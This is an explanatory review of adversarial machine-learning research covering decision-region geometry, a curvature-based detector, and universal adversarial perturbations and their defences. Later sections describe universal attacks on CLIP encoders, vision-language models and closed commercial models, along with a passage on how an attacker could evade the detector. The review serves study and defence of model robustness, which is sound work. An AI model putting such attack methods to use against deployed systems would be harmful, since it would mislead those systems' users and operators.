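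The main rival approach avoids sampling. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds networks whose layers never enlarge the difference between two inputs, so the top score's lead gives a safe radius. The guarantee is certain rather than statistical, and computing it takes one run of the network. Its two-billion-parameter ImageNet classifier reached a certified accuracy of 22.4% at radius 1, compared with 14.2% for the earlier network of this kind in the paper's comparison. Smoothing had already reached 37% at that radius in 2019, with higher accuracy on unaltered images (57% against 41%).

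## The shape of classification regions and decision boundaries

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, found evidence that the inputs a network gives the same label, such as "puma", form one large connected region rather than thousands of small islands around individual photographs. This holds even though a tiny perturbation can push almost any photograph out of its region. Whenever they picked two inputs with the same label, they could find a path between them along which the label stayed the same. They also found that the decision boundary near natural images was almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in a few. Adversarial perturbations pointed along the curved directions much more than random noise did.

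### Looking for paths inside a region

A region is path-connected if, for any two points in it, some unbroken path between them stays inside. To look for a path between two inputs x₁ and x₂ with the same label, Fawzi and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Test points along the straight line from x₁ to x₂. If they all have the right label, stop.
2. Otherwise, take the midpoint (x₁ + x₂)/2. If it has a different label, add the smallest perturbation that gives it the label of x₁ and x₂.
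3. Repeat the procedure on each half of the path.

For example, suppose the line between two puma photographs passes through the "lynx" region in the middle. The search nudges the midpoint back into the "puma" region and tests the two lines that join it to the photographs. If either line still crosses the "lynx" region, the search nudges that line's midpoint too.

Fawzi and colleagues ran the search on the ImageNet network CaffeNet, with 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds:

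- two photographs that the network gives the same label;
- a photograph, and a second one that had a different label until an adversarial perturbation gave it the label of the first;
- a photograph, and an image of random noise perturbed in the same way.

The search found a path for every pair. GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152 gave similar results. The paths had about ten intermediate points on average and were only 0.01% longer than a straight line. A path of that length with a single bend in the middle would still stray from the line by about 0.7% of the distance between the two images.

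Step 2 is an adversarial attack, which helps explain why the search succeeds so easily. If a tiny change can give almost any input a new label, a tiny change can also move a midpoint from outside the desired region into it. A region can therefore be connected and still have a boundary very close to every photograph in it.

The regions are not convex, because the straight line between two points in a region sometimes leaves it. In one example, the line between two photographs crossed four other regions. Fawzi and colleagues also tested three ImageNet networks on random mixtures of images with the same label, such as 70% of one photograph and 30% of another. A mixture of two images kept the label about 80% of the time, so at most about 80% of the straight lines between such images can lie wholly inside the region. The study's preprint, *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017),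 adds that mixtures of five or more images usually have a different label.

### Why the paths are not a proof

Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only separate points on each path, so a path could cross a sliver of another region between two of them. The gap between neighbouring points was one ten-thousandth of the distance between the original images. If that distance equals the norm of one image, the gap is about 1/27 of the DeepFool estimate of CaffeNet's average distance to the boundary. Such a small gap makes an unnoticed crossing unlikely where the boundary is smooth, but doesn't rule it out.

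Small islands could also exist where nobody has looked. When all 1,000 pairs of one kind succeed, the failure rate for such pairs is probably below 0.3%, but this estimate applies only to inputs chosen in the same way. The tests would miss an island that contains no photograph and that perturbations from other images rarely reach.

Proofs of connectedness exist only for networks with narrow layers. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein proved in 2018 that every region is connected if no layer is wider than the one before it, starting from the input, and the weights and activation function meet certain conditions. The activation function must be strictly increasing and able to take any value, which excludes ReLU. In *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (2018), Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder proved that if no layer is wider than the input, every separate piece of a region extends to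 infinity. This result is weaker than connectedness, but it covers ReLU.

Neither theorem applies to the usual image networks. The first layer of VGG-19, for instance, computes 64 values for each pixel, while the input has only three per pixel. Beise and colleagues also describe a ReLU network with a region that is disconnected within a bounded square of inputs. Pixel values are bounded too, so even pieces of a region that extend to infinity could be separate among valid images.

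A connected region can also look fragmented in a low-dimensional slice, just as a flat cut through a horseshoe can show two separate pieces of metal. *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space* (2025) counts the connected pieces in such slices. The count correlates with the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's performance on its training data and on new data. The number of pieces in a slice can therefore be informative about the network even if each class has only one region in the full space.

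### Loops and holes

A region can be path-connected and still have a hole. For example, a path can join any two points of a flat ring, but a loop around the hole cannot shrink to a point without leaving the ring. A region is simply connected if it is path-connected and every loop in it can shrink to a point inside it. Equivalently, every loop is the edge of some surface within the region.

In three dimensions, a loop can slip around a ball-shaped hole, but an infinitely long rod traps any loop that circles it. Similar obstacles exist in any higher dimension, so the question is not trivial even for images with thousands of dimensions.

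In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) tested whether they could fill loops in this way. They joined four images with the same label into a loop, using the path search of Fawzi and colleagues. They then stretched a simple surface across the loop, keeping the loop fixed, and tested the labels on a grid of points. They divided any patch that contained a wrong label into four. If a new corner inside the loop had the wrong label, they used a version of DeepFool to move it back into the region.

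They divided patches up to 14 times. They accepted a large patch if every grid point had the right label, and a small patch if its four corners did. "Small" meant that no two corners differed by more than about half a brightness level (out of 256) per pixel value. If any patch still failed at the depth limit, they counted the loop as unresolved.

They tested one loop for each of the 1,000 labels on six ImageNet networks, and filled all 6,000.

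| Network | Loops filled | Filled without dividing the surface | Mean number of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 15.9% | 15,644 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 6.5% | 24,248 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 8.4% | 21,188 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 1,000 of 1,000 | 38.6% | 5,198 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 27.9% | 6,799 |
| Swin-T | 1,000 of 1,000 | 41.5% | 4,462 |

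The three newer networks, at the bottom of the table, needed far fewer patches. Swaminathan and Akgün warn against attributing this to the architectures, since each network had its own set of loops. On two of the networks, for about one class in five, joining the same four images in a different order changed whether the surface needed dividing.

To check that the procedure did not always succeed, they also tried it on an artificial region with a known hole. When the hole's radius was half a brightness level or more, the procedure correctly left the loop around it unresolved. At a quarter of a level or less, the procedure missed the hole and accepted the surface.

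They also compared trained and untrained networks on CIFAR-100, an image collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. They filled all 2,000 loops in the trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in the untrained ones. The simple starting surface had the right label at 82% of its points in the trained networks and 7% in the untrained ones. This suggests that training makes the regions simpler, but the comparison is imperfect. An untrained network gives nearly every image the same label, so Swaminathan and Akgün had to subtract each class's average score to get a variety of labels, which created a different classifier.

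The test's main weakness is its resolution. Changing every pixel value in an ImageNet picture by half a brightness level gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 0.76, roughly eight times that of SuperDeepFool's median perturbation for an ordinary ResNet-50. A small patch with four correct corners could therefore contain inputs with other labels. Most such patches probably don't, because most directions run nearly parallel to the boundary. When Swaminathan and Akgün tested two of the finished surfaces more densely, 8,444 of 8,450 points had the right label, and the other six were all inside small patches.

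The loops also run along nearly straight paths between photographs, so they would miss a hole elsewhere in a region. The results make large holes among natural images unlikely, but provide little evidence about very small or remote ones.

### Measuring how the boundary bends

Connectedness doesn't determine how the boundary bends close to an image, which matters more to an attacker. To measure this at a boundary point z, let F be the rival class's score minus the score of the image's own class, so that F = 0 on the boundary. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of F. The normal curvature in a direction v along the boundary is

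κ(z, v) = vᵀHv / (‖v‖₂² ‖∇F(z)‖₂)

It is positive where the boundary bends towards the image, negative where it bends away, and zero where it is flat.

Suppose the boundary is a circle of radius 5 and the image lies outside it. Then F(z) = 25 − z₁² − z₂² describes the boundary. Each second derivative is −2 and the gradient has length 10 on the circle, so κ = −2/10 = −0.2, or minus one divided by the radius. The sign of κ depends on which side of the boundary the image is on. If the image is inside the circle, the two classes swap roles, so F changes sign and κ = +0.2.

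In d dimensions, the boundary has d − 1 principal curvatures at each point. The first is the largest value of κ in any direction along the boundary, the next is the largest value at right angles to that direction, and so on. They are eigenvalues of PHP/‖∇F(z)‖₂, where P removes a vector's component along the normal. Principal curvatures describe the boundary at a single point, whereas the ball-based measure of 2016 describes the whole boundary.

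Fawzi and colleagues computed all 3,071 principal curvatures of the decision boundary near each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, for the networks LeNet and NIN. Most were close to zero. A few were clearly positive or negative, and the negative ones outweighed the positive ones, so on average the boundary bent away from the image.

In his 2019 thesis, Moosavi Dezfooli uses this pattern to resolve an apparent contradiction in the group's work. Networks respond to random noise as if the boundary were flat, but the group had also linked strong curvature to universal perturbations, each of which fools a network on most images. Both can be true if the boundary is flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few.

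For ReLU networks, the measured curvature depends on the scale. *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues, 2019) shows that networks built from ReLU and similar functions divide the input space into convex cells with flat sides, and that the scores are linear within each cell. H is therefore zero inside a cell, and the boundary bends only where it passes from one cell to the next.

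One way to measure such bending is to compare the gradients at two points a distance h apart, which Moosavi Dezfooli does when he studies the curvature of the loss:

Hv ≈ [∇F(z + hv) − ∇F(z)] / h

If the boundary has a single one-degree crease between the two points, the curvature is about 0.17 for h = 0.1 and 0.017 for h = 1. Two studies of the same ReLU network can therefore report very different curvatures if they measure over different distances.

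### Curved directions that images share

The strongly curved directions were similar for different images. Fawzi and colleagues collected the most curved directions near 100 training images and extracted the 200 directions that best summarised them. They then measured the boundary near 1,000 new images and found it much more curved in the leading shared directions than in random ones. Displayed as images, the leading directions look like small patches of stripes.

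The next table shows how much of each image change lies in the subspace spanned by these 200 directions. A value of 1 means the change lies entirely in the subspace, and 0 means it is at right angles to the subspace.

| Change to the image | LeNet | NIN |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Adversarial perturbation (DeepFool) | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |
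| Image gradient | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The value for random noise matches the value expected by chance, √(200/3,072) ≈ 0.255. Adversarial perturbations have a much larger share in the subspace, but they still lie mostly outside it. On LeNet, the part inside the subspace has 0.64 of the perturbation's length and the part orthogonal to it has 0.77. These add up to more than 1 because lengths at right angles combine by their squares. In squared length, the 200 directions hold 41% of the perturbation, though they make up only 6.5% of the dimensions.

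The difference between two images lies almost entirely outside the subspace. This fits the path search, in which nearly straight paths between images kept the same label. The image gradient describes how brightness changes from one pixel to the next, so adding a little of it shifts the picture slightly. The share of the gradient that lies in the subspace is about the same as for random noise. Fawzi and colleagues explain this by noting that the network must give the same label to slightly shifted pictures.

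They then added noise to the images, either inside the subspace or at right angles to it. LeNet mislabelled far more images when the noise was inside. They concluded that the curved directions are the ones in which the network is vulnerable.

Curvature may not be the only reason, however. The subspace also contains much of the adversarial perturbation, which points roughly along the normal vector and so is the shortest way across even a flat boundary. Because this share is 0.64, noise inside the subspace moves an image about three times as far along that direction as noise of equal length outside it. Noise inside the subspace would therefore be more harmful even if the boundary were flat. The experiment shows that the 200 directions are dangerous, but it cannot separate the effect of curvature from that of the normal vector.

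Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, tested the role of curvature more directly by moving images along single directions. For each class, they used DeepFool to push images of other classes to that class's boundary, averaged the matrices H there, and extracted the most curved directions from the average. If the boundary bends towards the images in some direction, a long enough step should cross it, whether forwards or backwards.

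As predicted, on the four combinations of network and dataset that Jetley and colleagues tested, larger steps along a positively curved direction, with either sign, moved more and more images into the class. For example, adding one faint striped pattern to a picture of a deer made NIN classify it as a frog. Steps along negatively curved directions moved images out of the class, and the theory predicts that steps along flat directions have little effect. Jetley and colleagues conclude that networks are most vulnerable along the same directions they use to tell classes apart.

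### A detector based on curvature

Fawzi and colleagues also used curvature to detect perturbed images. On average, the boundary bends away from a typical photograph. A DeepFool perturbation moves the photograph just across the boundary, so the same part of the boundary now bends towards it, and the average of the principal curvatures changes from negative to positive.

This held for most CIFAR-10 images. On LeNet, the boundary bent away from 97% of the original images and towards 96% of the perturbed ones. On NIN, the figures were 94% and 93%. The preprint's table lists these results with the opposite signs, probably because it subtracts the two class scores in the opposite order from the detection algorithm.

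A decision boundary can bend away from the natural images on both of its sides because different stretches of it can bend in different directions. Moosavi Dezfooli explains that natural images are so sparse in the input space that two of them never lie exactly opposite each other, so each image is near its own stretch of boundary.

Computing every principal curvature would take too long for ImageNet, where H has more than 22 billion entries. The detector estimates the average instead:

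1. For each rival class, compute the curvature in a number of random directions. To save time, do this at the image itself instead of at the nearest boundary point.
2. Average the results over all directions and rival classes.
3. If the average is below a threshold t, treat the image as natural. If it is above t, treat it as perturbed, and take the rival class with the highest positive curvature as the original label.

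For instance, if DeepFool has changed an image's label from "cat" to "dog", the boundary with "cat" should bend towards the image more strongly than the other boundaries do, so the detector returns "cat".

With the best threshold, the detector was over 95% accurate on GoogLeNet. With t = 0, it recovered the correct label for 92% of perturbed images on GoogLeNet, 88% on CaffeNet and 74% on VGG-19. It needed no training on perturbed images, and it did better than SafetyNet, another detector from 2017.

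A detector with 95% accuracy would still raise many false alarms where attacks are rare. If it misclassifies 5% of natural images and 5% of perturbed ones, and one image in 1,000 is perturbed, about 98% of its alarms are false.

The detector also became less accurate when Fawzi and colleagues multiplied the perturbations by 2 and by 5. They expected this, because the method depends on the shape of the boundary very close to the image. They suggested combining their detector with others, which perform worst on very small perturbations.

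Fawzi and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knows about the detector. Such an attacker could easily weaken it by pushing the image well past the boundary. This would still change the picture very little, because even five times DeepFool's average perturbation for GoogLeNet is less than 1% of the image's length as a vector. A more careful attacker could estimate the average curvature during the attack and look for a perturbation that keeps it negative. The 95% figure is for ordinary DeepFool perturbations, and the detector could be much less accurate against an attacker who tries to evade it.

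## Universal perturbations

A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that changes a network's label on most images it is added to. An attacker can compute it once and add it to images taken later, whereas DeepFool and similar attacks need a new computation for every image. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, mention a semi-transparent sticker on a camera, which adds nearly the same pattern to every picture the camera takes.

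Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that such patterns exist for six ImageNet networks and can be almost invisible. They call a vector v universal if it meets two conditions:

1. ‖v‖p ≤ ξ
2. P(k̂(x + v) ≠ k̂(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

The first condition limits the size of v to ξ. In the second, x is a randomly chosen natural image, and δ is the largest share of images that may keep their label. If δ = 0.2, v must change the label of at least 80% of images. Nobody can test every natural image, so researchers use a test set to estimate the share whose label changes, which they call the fooling rate.

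### How the algorithm builds one vector

The 2016 algorithm works through a set of images and adds a small push for each one that v does not yet fool:

1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take the next image xᵢ. If v already changes its label, skip it.
3. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra perturbation Δvᵢ that changes the label of xᵢ + v.
4. Add Δvᵢ to v. If the result is larger than ξ, project it back to the nearest vector within the limit.
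5. After each pass through the images, measure the fooling rate on them. Stop if it has reached 1 − δ, and otherwise start another pass.

For the ℓ2 norm, the projection shrinks v to length ξ without changing its direction. For ℓ∞, it clips every entry of v to the range [−ξ, ξ].

Suppose v has two entries and an ℓ2 length of at most 1.5, and there are three images. A's label changes if v₁ ≥ 1, B's if v₂ ≥ 1, and C's if 0.6v₁ + 0.8v₂ ≥ 1. The algorithm moves v from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to change A's label, then to (1, 1), which has length 1.41, to change B's. C's label has already changed because 0.6 + 0.8 is more than 1, so the algorithm skips C and has changed all three labels in one pass.

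With a limit of 1.2, the algorithm does much worse. The projection shrinks (1, 1) to about (0.85, 0.85), which fools only C. More passes don't help, because the pushes for A and B keep undoing each other, and every pass ends with only C fooled. The vector (1, 0.5) has length 1.12 and would fool both A and C, so the algorithm can miss a better solution within the limit. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that they were looking for a universal perturbation that is small enough, not the smallest one.

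### The ImageNet experiments

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed each v from 10,000 training images, ten per class, and tested it on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. With pixel values from 0 to 255, they set ξ to 10 for ℓ∞ and 2,000 for ℓ2, each about 4% of the norm of an average image. The last column of the table gives the range of the ℓ∞ perturbation's fooling rates on the other five networks.

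| Network | Fooling rate, ℓ2 | Fooling rate, ℓ∞ | Same ℓ∞ vector on the other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |

The rates on the 10,000 images used to compute v were at most 2.4 percentage points higher than these, so v was not just tuned to those images. Random vectors of ℓ2 length 2,000 changed only 10% of CaffeNet's labels.

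A universal perturbation has to be longer than one made for a single image. The universal ℓ2 perturbations are 4% as long as the image, which is about 15 times the average length of DeepFool's perturbations for CaffeNet and 21 times the average for GoogLeNet.

Universal perturbations also worked across networks. The vector computed for VGG-19 changed at least 53% of labels on every other network, and the one for VGG-16 had a slightly higher minimum. Rates were highest between similar networks, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. An attacker could therefore compute v on a public network and use it against one whose weights are secret, though with less success. For example, GoogLeNet's vector changed 79% of labels on GoogLeNet but at most 46% on any other network.

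Using only 500 images, or one for every two classes, the algorithm found a vector that changed GoogLeNet's labels for more than 30% of the validation images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute this to similarities in the orientation of the decision boundary near different images.

A single network also has many different universal perturbations. Taking the images in a different order gave a different vector, and any two of five such vectors for GoogLeNet were at least 84 degrees apart (a cosine of at most 0.1), although the patterns look alike to a person.

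For each class, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues recorded the label that most of its images received after the perturbation. On GoogLeNet, most classes ended up with one of a few dominant labels, even though the algorithm was not designed to target them. In 2016 the researchers hypothesized that the regions for these labels take up a large part of the input space, but the experiment did not test this.

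### Why a fooling rate is not a fall in accuracy

The fooling rate counts every change of label, whether or not the original label was right. Out of 100 ImageNet photographs, GoogLeNet labels about 69 correctly without any attack, and a fooling rate of 79% leaves 21 labels unchanged.

With those numbers, accuracy could end up anywhere from zero to 52%. It would be zero if the 21 unchanged labels were all wrong and none of the new labels were right, and 52% if the 21 were all right and the perturbation corrected all 31 mistakes. Corrections are probably rare, because most images move to a few dominant labels. If there are none, and the perturbation changes right and wrong labels at the same rate, accuracy falls from 69% to about 14%.

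Later studies often report error rates or relative losses of accuracy instead, so their percentages are not directly comparable with those of 2016.

### Defences

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried to protect VGG-F by training it on perturbed images. They computed ten universal perturbations and trained the network for five more epochs, adding one of the ten to each image with a probability of one half. A new universal perturbation computed for the retrained network had a fooling rate of 76.2%, down from 93.7% before retraining, and the error rate on unaltered images rose slightly. When they repeated the procedure, the fooling rate was 80.0%, and further rounds did not bring it below 76.2%.

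Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, find this weak result unsurprising. The ten perturbations stay the same throughout training, so the network can learn to resist those ten and remain vulnerable to others. Computing a new universal perturbation at every training step is the obvious remedy, but it takes far too long.

Mummadi and colleagues developed a substitute that requires less computation, called shared adversarial training. Ordinary adversarial training computes a separate perturbation for each image in a batch. Shared adversarial training divides the batch into groups and computes one perturbation per group, using the average loss over the group's images. For instance, a batch of 128 images in groups of 64 needs only two perturbations.

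The method rests on an ordering of the worst-case average losses:

no perturbation ≤ one for all images ≤ one per group ≤ one per image

Each step to the right gives the attacker more freedom, so the loss cannot fall. Training against one perturbation per group therefore puts a tighter limit on the loss from a universal perturbation than training against one per image, and takes about the same amount of computation.

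Mummadi and colleagues measured robustness by searching for the smallest ℓ∞ limit, on the 0–255 scale, at which a universal perturbation made the network mislabel 75% of images. They used a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a larger one on 200 ImageNet classes.

| Data and training | Accuracy without an attack | ℓ∞ limit for 75% errors |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 93.3% | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10, shared, same accuracy | 93.3% | 22.7 |
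| CIFAR-10, shared, lower accuracy | 90% | 44.1 |
| ImageNet subset, ordinary | 77.6% | 8.4 |
| ImageNet subset, shared, same accuracy | 77.6% | 15.0 |
| ImageNet subset, shared, lower accuracy | 72.7% | 25.6 |

At a limit of 25.6 the pattern is plainly visible, so the defence makes the attack much less stealthy. Sharing accounts for only part of the gain, since on CIFAR-10 ordinary adversarial training came within about 5 brightness levels of shared training at the same accuracy. Both did better than the 2016 defence, which also took 3,118 seconds per epoch, compared with 189 for shared training.

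Mummadi and colleagues found that shared training protected a network better than ordinary adversarial training against universal perturbations, but worse against perturbations computed separately for each picture. The network labels every pixel of a street scene, and the attacker tried to make it output the same false scene for every picture. A universal perturbation needed an ℓ∞ size of at most 20 on the undefended network, 63 after ordinary adversarial training and 112 after shared training. Perturbations computed for each picture needed a size of 11 after ordinary adversarial training, but only 5.9 after shared training. They suggest that shared training mostly teaches the network to resist added patterns, which are all a universal perturbation can produce, whereas a perturbation made for one picture can erase its edges.

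*Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) further reduces the computation the defence needs by keeping a single perturbation throughout training. Each step updates the perturbation once to raise the loss and updates the weights to lower it. This takes almost no more computation than ordinary training, whereas shared training takes about 20 times as much, according to Zhang and colleagues. Mummadi and colleagues question whether a perturbation that changes so slowly can keep up with the changing weights.

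More recently, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) observed in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* that a small number of features usually dominate a network's decision under a universal perturbation. This effect appears as abnormal entropy in the hidden layers, where entropy measures how evenly activity is spread. Their defence retrains the network to suppress the effect, and they tested it on seven networks against five kinds of universal attack.

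### Direct optimisation and attacks without data

The 2016 algorithm is slow because it runs DeepFool on one image at a time. Newer attacks treat v like the weights of a network and update it in small steps, much as projected gradient descent does, but they average the gradient over a batch of images.

The usual training loss causes a problem here because it has no upper bound. Suppose v could lower the probability of the correct class to 0.0001 on one image and leave it at 0.9 on another, or lower it to 0.1 on both. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, so the totals are about 9.3 and 4.6. Maximising the loss favours the first option, which fools the network on only one image. Mummadi and colleagues therefore cap each image's loss at −log 0.2, or about 1.6. The totals become 1.7 and 3.2, so the second option now has the higher loss. Shafahi and colleagues also clip the loss.

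The next table gives fooling rates that Zhang and colleagues collected from the literature, for attackers who know the network's weights. NAG trains a second network to generate universal perturbations, while DF-UAP and Cos-UAP optimise v directly.

| Method | Images used | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 algorithm | ImageNet | 77.8% | 78.9% | 84.0% |
| NAG | ImageNet | 83.8% | 90.4% | 87.2% |
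| DF-UAP | ImageNet | 95.0% | 88.9% | 90.1% |
| Cos-UAP | ImageNet | 96.4% | 90.5% | 90.2% |
| Fast Feature Fool | none | 43.6% | 56.4% | – |
| GD-UAP | none | 64.7% | 71.4% | 37.3% |
| DF-UAP | other photographs | 91.6% | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Cos-UAP | artificial jigsaw patterns | 86.8% | 87.6% | 65.4% |

The last four rows show what an attacker can do without the network's training data. Fast Feature Fool searches for a pattern that makes the units in every layer respond as strongly as possible, which disturbs the features the network extracts from a real image. Using unrelated photographs to compute the perturbation works much better. Zhang and colleagues explain that a universal perturbation has recognisable features of its own, and that the photograph acts on the network like noise added to those features. When they aimed a perturbation at the class "sea lion", for example, a person could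 make out something like a sea lion in it.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a perturbation with a higher fooling rate on its own network transfers better to others, but their figures include clear exceptions. The version of DF-UAP that uses other photographs changed 92.5% of labels on VGG-19, but the same vector changed only 35.4% on ResNet-152. The 2016 vector changed 77.8% on VGG-19 and 58.0% on ResNet-152. Evidently, optimising a perturbation strongly against one network can make it depend on that network's peculiarities.

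Universal perturbations are also sensitive to small changes in the pattern. A sticker on a camera may sit at an angle, or lose contrast in bad weather. Xu and Singh (2022), in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, found that standard universal perturbations lose much of their effect when the pattern is rotated, rescaled or changed in brightness before it is added to the image. Their method tests each candidate under many random transformations and keeps improving it until it works under most of them. The resulting perturbations were up to 23% more robust than those from the alternatives they tried. They ran these tests on a computer, without printing any stickers.

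### Speech and text

Universal perturbations also exist for speech. The first versions, in 2019, closely followed the 2016 algorithm and added one fixed sound to any recording of a spoken command. According to Zhang and colleagues, a later attack on speaker recognition simulated room echoes while optimising the perturbation, which made it considerably more effective after distortion. The attack was tested on recordings of 109 speakers.

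Text needs a different definition, because a word can't be changed by a small amount such as 4%. In 2019, Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues searched for a fixed sequence of words that lowers a text classifier's accuracy when inserted into any sentence. Another group found short sequences, called universal triggers, that push a model towards a particular answer. Zhang and colleagues note that these sequences make no sense and are easy for a reader to spot, unlike image perturbations, which the limit ξ keeps nearly invisible. A 2020 attack used natural-sounding phrases instead.

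### Image–text encoders

The 2016 finding still holds for recent models whose weights are public. Many of them build on CLIP, a method that trains an image encoder and a text encoder together. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training brings the embeddings of a picture and its caption close together. To classify a picture, the system picks the class name whose embedding is closest to the picture's.

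Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, searched for one perturbation v that fools many CLIP encoders. Their method changes v to make the embedding of x + v differ as much as possible from that of x. It draws on up to 64 public encoders but uses only a few at each step, preferring those that the current v fools least. The ℓ∞ limit on v was 12 on the 0–255 scale.

They tested the result on nine encoders outside the collection and on eight image datasets. They defined the success rate as the relative loss of accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 20% counts as 75%.

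| Perturbation | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 51.6% |
| Their method, one encoder | 48.4% |
| Their method, 16 encoders | 69.2% |
| Their method, 64 encoders | 75.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from having many encoders. When Huang and colleagues picked encoders at random from the 16, the success rate was 66.9%, only 2.3 percentage points lower than with their selection rule.

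The same vectors also affected language models that use a CLIP encoder to process images, although the attack was not designed for them and the losses were smaller. The quality score for captions of photographs fell by 64% on BLIP-2, 53% on OpenFlamingo, 30% on LLaVA and 29% on MiniGPT-4. Accuracy on a set of questions about pictures fell by between 18% and 54% in relative terms.

A language model may also receive several images at once, only some of which the attacker controls. In *LAMP*, Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026) computed two universal perturbations on one open model, Mantis-CLIP, and added them to two of the images in each query. They trained the perturbations to draw the model's attention from the unaltered images to the altered ones. Across seven open models and five sets of questions, the attack succeeded 75.8% of the time on average, compared with 56.3% for the strongest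 earlier attacks. The ℓ∞ limit was again 12. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines a universal image perturbation with a fixed replacement word in the accompanying text.

An attacker with full access to the model can do even more damage. In *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation*, Shen, Liu and Ding (2026) attacked SAM3, a recent model that follows an object through a video and marks its outline in every frame. They added the same pattern to every frame, keeping the ℓ∞ limit of 10 used in 2016. On a standard set of videos, this lowered SAM3's score for matching the true outlines from 92.2 to 8.4 out of 100. The best earlier attack lowered it only to 55.4.

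The difference comes from attacking SAM3's memory. The model stores a description of the object from the first frame and compares later frames with it. Earlier attacks were mostly designed to make the predicted outline disappear, but traces of the object stayed in the memory and the model could find it again. Shen and colleagues instead trained their pattern to corrupt the stored description and to blur the comparison in later frames. The attack was less effective on a harder set of videos, where it lowered the score from 60.3 to 24.6.

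### Closed commercial models

Evidence is more mixed for commercial models with secret weights. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, tried to make such models describe any picture as if it were a target image chosen by the attacker, such as one of a cat. For each of 100 targets, they optimised one perturbation on public encoders using 20 pictures, with an ℓ∞ limit of 16, and tested it on 30 new pictures.

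The commercial model captioned both the altered image and the target image, and a separate GPT-based judge rated how similar the two captions were on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack counted as successful if the rating was above 0.3. The table also shows how often the caption contained keywords chosen for the target, and includes results for FOA-Attack, an earlier attack that computes a separate perturbation for each image.

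| Test | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, new pictures: similarity above 0.3 | 61.7% | 56.7% | 15.9% |
| Universal, new pictures: at least one of three keywords | 52.0% | 52.6% | 14.5% |
| Universal, new pictures: all three keywords | 9.9% | 9.9% | 2.2% |
| FOA-Attack, its own pictures: similarity above 0.3 | 93.0% | 85.4% | 18.0% |
| FOA-Attack, reused on new pictures: similarity above 0.3 | 3.3% | 3.1% | 2.6% |

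One fixed pattern can therefore steer some commercial models towards a chosen subject on most new pictures. This task is harder than the 2016 one, where any change of label counted as a success. But the limit on the pattern's size was 60% higher than in 2016, most attempts failed on Claude, and the captions seldom matched the target in detail.

As in 2016, the universal perturbation worked better when it was made from more pictures. For GPT-4o, using two pictures instead of 20 produced a perturbation that succeeded on only 9% of new pictures. The success rate rose to 27% with five pictures and 42% with ten.

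The threshold of 0.3 is lenient, and success rates depend heavily on the threshold chosen. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) tested attacks that compute a new perturbation for each picture. One of them, M-Attack, succeeded on GPT-4o 22.4% of the time at a threshold of 0.8 and 6.4% at 0.9. Lu and colleagues measured 91.2% for the same attack at 0.3, though with different pictures.

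Newer commercial models are still vulnerable to perturbations made for a single picture. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), such an attack succeeded 66.7% of the time on average against three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. This does not show that a universal perturbation would work on them. On GPT-4o, FOA-Attack's perturbations succeeded on 93% of the pictures they were made for but almost never on other pictures.

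## Why universal perturbations exist

A fixed vector can change the labels of most images only if the directions from different images to their nearest decision boundaries are correlated. If these directions were random and independent, any fixed vector would act like random noise, with only about 1/√d of its length pointing towards the nearest boundary, where d is the input dimension. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that random noise needs an ℓ2 length of about 20,000 to fool CaffeNet on most ImageNet images, with pixel values from 0 to 255. Their universal perturbations needed a length of only 2,000.

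The universal perturbation changed 85% of CaffeNet's labels. Other vectors of the same length changed far fewer, including a perturbation made for one random image, the sum of the perturbations for many images, and the average ImageNet picture.

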